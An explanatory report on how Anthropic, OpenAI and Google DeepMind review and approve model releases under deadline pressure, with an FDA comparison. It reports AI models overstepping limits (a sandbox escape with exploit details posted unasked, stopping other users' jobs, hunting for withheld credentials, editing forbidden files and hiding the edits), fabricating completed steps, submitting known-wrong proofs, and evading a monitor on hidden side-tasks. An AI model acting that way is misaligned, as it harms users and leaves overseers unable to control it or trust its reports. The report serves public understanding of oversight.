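# How AI Companies Review Safety-Relevant Changes Before Release When Time Is Short

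## What is a release sign-off, and who gives it at an AI company?

A release sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body to allow the release of a new AI model or a change to an existing one. For a frontier AI model, meaning one near the limit of what current systems can do, the company that built the model gives the sign-off under a safety policy it wrote itself, whereas a government agency gives final approval for an airliner or a new medicine. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to document how they assess severe risks, but the company still decides whether to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document.

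The companies covered here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Almost all the public evidence about their sign-offs comes from their own descriptions of how the process should run. Those descriptions are decent evidence of who holds formal authority, but much weaker evidence of how any particular decision was made.

### The layers of a deployed system

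What a user talks to is a stack of parts, and the company can change each one separately. A change to any of them counts as an update:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation
- safety classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block some of them
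- tools, such as web search or access to files, and the "scaffold", the software that lets the model use them
- routing, the rules that decide which model answers a given request
- settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers

A change to any layer can alter how safe the whole system is, even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic also found that the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its consumer site improved the results.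 Deleting those instructions would presumably undo the improvement, even without retraining.

Settings and tools change what a model can do, and therefore how it scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, describes four "effort" settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, the model scored 55.1% at low effort and 65.4% at the maximum. On one automated research test, an experimental scaffold got more than twice the performance of Anthropic's standard one. A test result therefore applies to the particular combination of model, settings and scaffold tested. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound because later scaffolds may get more out of the same weights. Routing a request to a different model can have a larger effect than any of these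 changes, because that model was trained differently.

The outer layers are also quick to change, and companies rely on that. Anthropic (2026) keeps plans from October 2024 on its policy page, in which it said it would regularly update its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and adjust the model's prompting when it could not patch a jailbreak at once. Spending weeks reviewing every such edit would leave users less safe, which is one reason companies do not put every update through the full chain.

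### Before training, before internal use, before public release

A company can require approval before it trains a model, before its own staff start using the model, or before the public gets access. Most of the attention goes to public release. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argues in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that approval at that point comes too late for some risks.

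METR compares AI models with ordinary products. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys happen before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can hurt people who never use it, even while it is still in the laboratory, and a test just before launch would come too late to prevent that. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and ending the training run doesn't remove that risk. Employees can misuse a model before anyone else has access to it. An AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) might also pursue goals that nobody intended during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

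METR wants companies to keep testing models before release, which it calls probably necessary. It asks them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, improve security and internal monitoring, and publicly disclose how they decide to scale up. It also wants them to forecast capabilities before training starts. The problem with approval at that point, the earliest one, is that there is no model to test yet, so whoever signs has to rely on a prediction.

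eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards. A release sign-off could not have prevented the incident, because nobody had yet proposed releasing the model.

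The companies have accepted METR's point in part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company reviews high-risk internal uses as well as public ones for models that could speed up AI research or escape human control. For misuse, such as help with weapons, it requires that review only for external deployment, because it says background checks and access restrictions already deal with insiders. METR and Google DeepMind disagree about whether internal uses need review for misuse, and neither offers data that would settle the question.

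### Evaluations, outside testers and system cards

During training, a company saves fixed versions of a model, called snapshots. The release candidate is the snapshot it proposes to release. Reviewers test these versions with evaluations, which range from automated question sets to trials with human experts. If a model fails a blocking evaluation, the release stops. The people who decide on the release can consider the results of other evaluations, but even an alarming result doesn't automatically stop it.

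Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations, scoring about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so the tests could no longer track progress. But Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability, which meant that no score on those tests could have triggered stronger safeguards under that policy.

Even when a threshold exists, someone has to interpret the result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured effects on simulated people. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own product shortly before launch.

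External testers are people outside the company who get access to a model, often before release, and report what they find. For Opus 4.6, they included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group. Anthropic writes that external testers' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. OpenAI commits to less, saying that it "may" seek such input. In both accounts, the testers advise the company, which makes the decision.

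A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and release decision. Anthropic publishes one alongside each model release, so the public learns about the decision too late to affect it.

### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 4.6

The Opus 4.6 card contains an unusually full account of a sign-off. It ran as follows.

1. Anthropic tested several snapshots during training and then the final release candidate. Some of the snapshots were "helpful-only", meaning versions without the safety training, which show what the model could do if it never refused. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so the company counted the scores of all of them in its assessment.
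2. The biology and cyber teams, with a new team called Takeoff Intel, evaluated the model for specific capabilities and summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report.
3. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed the report and criticised it.
4. The report and the criticism went to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the safety policy. Throughout the process the company kept collecting evidence, including from uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), and it consulted outside experts on the final results.
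5. Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, the stress testers commented on it, and the two executives made the determination.

Those two executives decided which AI Safety Level applied to the model, meaning which package of security and misuse protections it needed. This was a narrower question than whether to release it. Anthropic then released the model under level 3. The approach goes back to an earlier version of the policy. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule that a model could stay at the lower level of protection only if the report made an affirmative case that it was far enough from the next threshold.

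By February 2026 that burden had become hard to meet. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company could have ruled this out easily if Opus 4.6 had scored low enough on benchmarks, but the model had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tooling. The survey was small, and the respondents had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic conceded that such assessments were more subjective than it would like, and on February 10, shortly after the launch, it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

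Staff working under time pressure also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results, which further limited the review's independence. Anthropic disclosed this and judged the risk insignificant for this model, but warned that the practice could become a problem with more capable ones.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic said in its announcement that one aim was to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. The new policy centres on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the company's models together. In April, Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

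System cards and Risk Reports now come out on different schedules. The Risk Report of August 2026 covers Anthropic's models as of July 15. When Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1, their system card explained how the new model changed that assessment. It also kept the August report's revised rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. A report that covers several models can catch danger that builds up across them, which a review of one launch at a time may miss.

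It has become harder to tell who decides, though. Anthropic named two executives in the February card, but in the September card's description of the risk assessment process, it writes that "we" make the final determination. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an anonymous summary, the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination in the card for the earlier Claude Fable 5. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't show whether the CEO still signs as well.

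### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of internal leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards reduce severe risks enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

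In 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that OpenAI was turning its safety committee into an independent board committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns. Zico Kolter chaired the committee, and company leadership was to brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a governance framework that it wrote for the new laws. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The newer document adds a useful requirement that the record of a decision include why OpenAI considers the remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Someone who later changes the system prompt or adds a tool could, in principle, check the change against those conditions. OpenAI allows itself lighter evaluations for updated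 models.

This chain is changing. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. That month, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups. The advisory group is separate from that team, but any advisory group depends on the staff who prepare its evidence, and it is not clear how the reorganisation affects that work.

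### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind publishes much more about how it assesses risk than about who accepts it. Under version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to critical capability levels. If the model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. External deployment can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function, and its governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

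Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council that includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, that evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises teams. The Launch Review forum is probably the framework's "governance function", or part of it, but Google does not say so.

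### Who can refuse

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Check outside the launch chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (as of Opus 4.6) | Evaluation teams, with a critique from Alignment Stress Testing | Responsible Scaling Officer and CEO | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with powers over external review since April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leadership | Board committee with authority to delay launches |
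| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council, with no stated power to refuse |

At all three companies, the people who decide on a release work for the business that wants the launch, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they run it. One advantage is that a chief executive can delay a product, move staff and spend money on a fix, which a safety team usually can't. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and the launch date, so a check from outside the management chain matters more than it would if the decision-maker had no stake in shipping.

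OpenAI's committee is the only body outside management with a publicly stated power to stop a launch. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from management, appoints members of the company's board. Since April 2026, it can also request external review of Risk Reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Anthropic does not list a veto over releases among these new powers. The company has also expanded the channels through which employees can report suspected breaches of the policy without going through the people who approve launches, but this does not give employees the power to stop a launch.

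OpenAI's committee can delay a launch, but its decision depends on what it is told. It learns about a model's safety evaluations from briefings by company leadership, who also approve the launch. If leadership didn't mention that the evaluations were rushed, or left a change out of the briefing, the committee would have to find out some other way.

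## How much time do reviewers get, and when has the release date moved instead?

Companies rarely publish how long reviewers had with a model before its release. Most of what the public knows about rushed evaluations comes from employees and outside testers who talked to journalists, usually anonymously. Most of these sources were unhappy with how short the testing was, and readers often get their accounts secondhand from other outlets. Information about delays comes mainly from the companies themselves, which want credit for holding a model back for safety.

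### From six months to a few days

GPT-4 is the usual point of comparison. OpenAI released it in 2023 after testers had spent up to six months on it. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a person familiar with the work, who said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. This is one anonymous recollection, and testers in 2023 were presumably still working out how to examine such a model, but a one-week review could easily have missed those capabilities.

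Members of OpenAI's safety team said the company squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), which retells a Washington Post story. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group learned that it would have only a limited time to analyse the results. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that this was not the best way to do it and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

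In these accounts, the employees complained mainly about the time and the order of events, while OpenAI defended the tests it had run, so the two sides conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI had reportedly sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests, and a source quoted by Windows Central said, "We basically failed at the process." Holding back a few features let OpenAI shrink the release without moving the date. This is a real precaution, but it only helps with risks from features the company can switch off.

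In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to an Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was testing o3 at the time, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change reckless, and cites OpenAI researchers who said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on "near final" versions of its models.

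OpenAI's point about automation is fair. Calendar days are a poor measure of review depth, meaning how much of a change and its effects reviewers examine before sign-off. A company can run thousands of automated questions in an afternoon and reuse tests that it had to invent for GPT-4, so the fall from six months to a few days probably overstates how much review OpenAI gave up. But some work is hard to speed up. An uplift trial needs human participants who spend time on a task with the model's help, and experts who probe a model by hand need time to learn what it can do. Companies can start this work earlier by testing a near-final version, though that leaves the last changes untested.

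By July 2026 outside testers were making the same complaint about the industry more generally. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests, so they hit the limit before they can run a large evaluation. The tests have also become longer and more expensive.

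Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. If he is right, public complaints probably understate the problem, because testers who object to a short review period risk losing access next time.

Reviewers do get longer access for other kinds of work. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter sharply critical of the company. METR read internal data and interviewed staff to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It wasn't reviewing a release candidate against a launch date, so the visit is weak evidence of how long METR gets for release reviews.

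### Twenty-four hours with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself described the best-documented short review, which it ran in February 2026 before giving its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model it had trained. Previously, employees could use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The capabilities Anthropic saw in this model worried it, so it added a 24-hour review to get some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. During that time, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agentic internal tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

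During those hours a team drawn from alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying their internal workings) and security ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They included:

- a scaled-up automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a variant in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
- tests of its ability to get round safeguards, and checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring low on tests for dangerous capabilities
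- a measurement of how much reasoning it could do in a single pass through the network, without writing any of it down
- a replay of a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents, with monitoring
- a review of its recent behaviour during reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or important cryptographic keys

The team compiled the findings into one recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before lifting the block. The team had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it disclosed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of acting on it. The warning signs were that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor flagging them, and that it sometimes fabricated steps it claimed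 to have completed or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

Anthropic opened the first version to internal use on February 24. It later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox (an isolated computer) and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it also stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user. Early versions also searched for login credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept its changes out of the file history.

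Anthropic says it did not catch the most concerning behaviours in the 24-hour window, and that they emerged only through monitored internal use. It also says it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. The failure is unusually useful because the company explained what went wrong, and the shortage of time was only part of the problem.

One problem was that some behaviours were too rare for a short test to find reliably. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each interaction, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent interactions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic estimates that the model broke a rule and then hid that it had done so in under 0.001% of interactions. Even at a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing a single case, and they would still have to notice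 it. Anthropic's full alignment assessment, which continued throughout the later stages of training, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted transcripts, so a second day of testing would not have supplied enough interactions.

Testers are more likely to catch misbehavior if they stage situations that tempt a model into it. But these incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated auditor struggled to fake sessions of that length convincingly. Restricting the model to a small group limited the damage it could do, but also the variety of work in which anyone saw it. The deadline pushed people to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded afterwards that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to find the technical faults in advance.

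Anthropic still thinks the step was worth having and plans to repeat it with rehearsals and more realistic tests. That seems reasonable for what it calls a coarse go/no-go check. But Anthropic found the serious problems by monitoring the model during real use, which supports giving a new model to a limited group early and watching it closely instead of relying on long artificial tests. The result is also uncomfortable, because the model was already working on Anthropic's real systems when the company learned what it did there.

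### Where the deadlines come from

People inside the companies most often attribute the time pressure to competition. The sources behind the April 2025 report said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same pressure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

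A launch event makes a release date harder to move. Once the invitations have gone out, anyone who asks for a one-week delay has to explain it to guests, partners and probably the press, when earlier it would have been an internal matter.

Investors also create deadlines. When safety staff raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models in early 2025, Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Scripps News describes the company as trying to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

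It isn't clear that investors punish delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on November 30, the day it announced that it had postponed training its next model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought about the delay.

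There is also a case for speed that doesn't depend on revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medical research enormously. If he is right, delay will also lead to preventable deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a leading company has more power to move others towards safer practices, but admits that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field.

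Others oppose any slowdown. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissing "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, who thinks AI companies should manage the safety risks themselves. Opponents also argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States.

These arguments are mostly about the pace of AI development over years, and they are much weaker as arguments against delaying a particular launch by a week. The better argument against delaying a single release is that the model may be useful for defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who maintain that software, but not while the company withholds the model. Anthropic took this seriously with Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations that look after important software while keeping it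 from the general public.

### When the date moved

Since early 2025, companies have held back models at several points. The November entries in this table show the date Amodei described the holds, which had begun earlier.

| Date | Model | What the company held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Launch, slightly delayed | Possible help with biological weapons |
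| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | General release | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Wide release, at the US government's request | Cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Some cyber functions | Cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Exceeding its authorised scope and reporting its work poorly |
| November 2026 | Anthropic models it did not name | General release | Misuse classifiers below the required standard |
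| November 2026 | An Anthropic model it did not name | Full internal use | More testing and stronger monitoring needed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Start of training, by at least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly late to allow more time for safety testing. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg story, reports that members of the safety team warned Amodei shortly before launch that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. He told them to take the time they needed, and after almost a week of tests they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Amodei called the decision to delay painful. This account relies partly on Amodei, who is shown in a good light, and the GPT-4o account relies on unhappy employees, so the difference between the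 two companies may be smaller than it looks.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public although no rule required it to. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, but Anthropic says its decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. Restricting a release reduces the number of people who can misuse a model only if the restriction holds, and Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

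GPT-5.6 is the only case in which a government applied the pressure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer the model to a short list of trusted partners first. The request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. According to Stan, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The government would share in deciding who got the model, which is a large departure from a system in which companies approve their own releases.

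In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions. eWeek had reported in August that the company's models were reaching the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, so that threshold probably influenced the restrictions.

OpenAI then decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Jain said OpenAI wants a model that persists when a task becomes difficult, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models, but that a persistent model is also more likely to go beyond what the user allowed. Anthropic had seen a similar problem with Mythos Preview, whose testers most often complained that it kept going when it should have waited for a human.

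The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of these to a failed blocking evaluation. Jain's remarks, as CBS News quotes them, include no score or cut-off, so an outsider can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the cut-off before it saw the results. The timing may also have mattered. OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and over the summer models it was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face. After those incidents, a launch that week would have been hard to defend whatever the test results.

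### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. The hold on releases is a separate decision, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* makes clear, and it has no end date. The press confused several separate decisions when Amodei published his second essay on November 30. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also treats the delay as a pause in a release.

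Amodei wrote that Anthropic would keep some new frontier models from general release until its misuse classifiers improved, because it had found they were not yet good enough for more capable models. He did not say what standard the classifiers had to meet. In the same passage, which CyberScoop quotes, he wrote that the company had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This looks like a longer version of the Mythos window, though Amodei gives no duration.

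Anthropic kept releasing new models, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News. Tech Trenches dates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9, ten days before the stock market listing. These releases are consistent with the hold if it covers only stronger models, but Anthropic gave up less commercially than some headlines implied.

The pretraining delay depended on whether Anthropic thought it was ready to train and protect the model, which did not exist yet and so could not be tested. The company used the time to make its weights harder to steal, review its training data and move staff to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

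Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still believes the company moved something, because the prospectus filed on October 26 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. This is a good reason to believe the delay happened. The November essay therefore repeated a disclosure that investors could have read five weeks earlier.

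Amodei's other measure gives reviewers a fixed amount of time. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Safety and security work is exempt and can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today.

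The two-week wait is fourteen times as long as the Mythos window, and it would come before one of the most consequential uses of a new model. But the exemption means the model may be running on internal systems throughout the wait, and the Mythos incidents happened during that kind of use. Anthropic also decides for itself which projects count as safety work, and the line is hard to draw because a better method for training a model to follow instructions can serve both safety and other purposes. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait Anthropic is trying out is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

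### Holding a model back without a rule

Executives made most of these decisions using their own judgement, sometimes informed by a test. In the public accounts, none of the holds happened because a model's test result crossed a numerical limit the company had published beforehand.

Anthropic's policy was once firmer. At the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it required the company to add protections if a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't add them immediately, it had to take temporary measures, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its launch, according to Infobae. Safety staff who wanted a delay could therefore cite this commitment as well as their concerns. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in the policy it adopted in February 2026. The holds that Amodei announced nine months later were voluntary,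 and he could also choose to end them.

Amodei still makes a broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice in time. OpenAI similarly promised, on the day of Amodei's essay, that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Tech Trenches observes that OpenAI's statement has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. An employee could not use either promise to stop a particular launch, because neither includes a result that would trigger it.

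Judgement has an advantage over rules because it can cover dangers the rules left out. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Mythos Preview arrived, and its executives withheld the model anyway. But the same executives face pressure from rivals and investors. A chief executive who held a model back while the company was well ahead might decide differently after losing the lead, even if the company's published commitments stayed the same. Nobody can count the launches where someone asked for more time and didn't get it, because those refusals become public only if an employee talks.

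Amodei has asked for a law that would take some of these decisions away from AI executives like himself. He suggests that a federal body could decide when a pause is warranted, and he wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and it would have needed to point to an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

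## What does a deadline do to the quality of a review?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how deadlines affect release reviews at AI companies. Such a study would need to compare how often problems occurred in similar models that got long and short reviews, but companies rarely publish review times. The best evidence comes from drug regulators and patent examiners, whose time limits researchers can measure. Both approve more when time is short. Researchers still disagree about whether medicines approved in a hurry are more dangerous.

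### New drugs just before the deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Critics thought it was too slow, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies now pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and the FDA must meet deadlines. It has six months to review a "priority" drug, one that looks like a significant improvement on existing treatments. Other drugs originally got twelve months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. The agency has to finish 90% of reviews on time, or it risks losing tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff.

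In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to have safety problems later (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the question using more years of data.

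The researchers first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992, and when Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from twelve months to ten, the peak moved to the tenth month. This is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when officials decided.

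Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs from after 1992 to see whether the deadline also changed how well the FDA decided. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the year of submission and the company's record. The deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning (the FDA's most serious label warning) and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common. These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

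Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. The agency also sent drugs to advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It may have skipped the committees most often right before a deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If this explanation is right, some of the harm came from good drugs with inadequate warnings. At an AI company, the equivalent last-minute work would be deciding on usage restrictions and monitoring, which could suffer even if the decision to release was sound.

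Officials have a reason to hurry because a missed deadline is visible and brings a quick penalty, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

### The FDA disputes the numbers

The FDA published its own count of approvals and safety problems through 2007. It counted a drug as a deadline approval only if it had approved the drug in the first round of review and in the last two months before the deadline.

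| When the FDA approved the drug | Drugs | Safety withdrawals | New boxed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two months before the deadline | 88 | 5 (5.7%) | 10 (11.4%) |
| Any other time | 226 | 6 (2.7%) | 19 (8.4%) |

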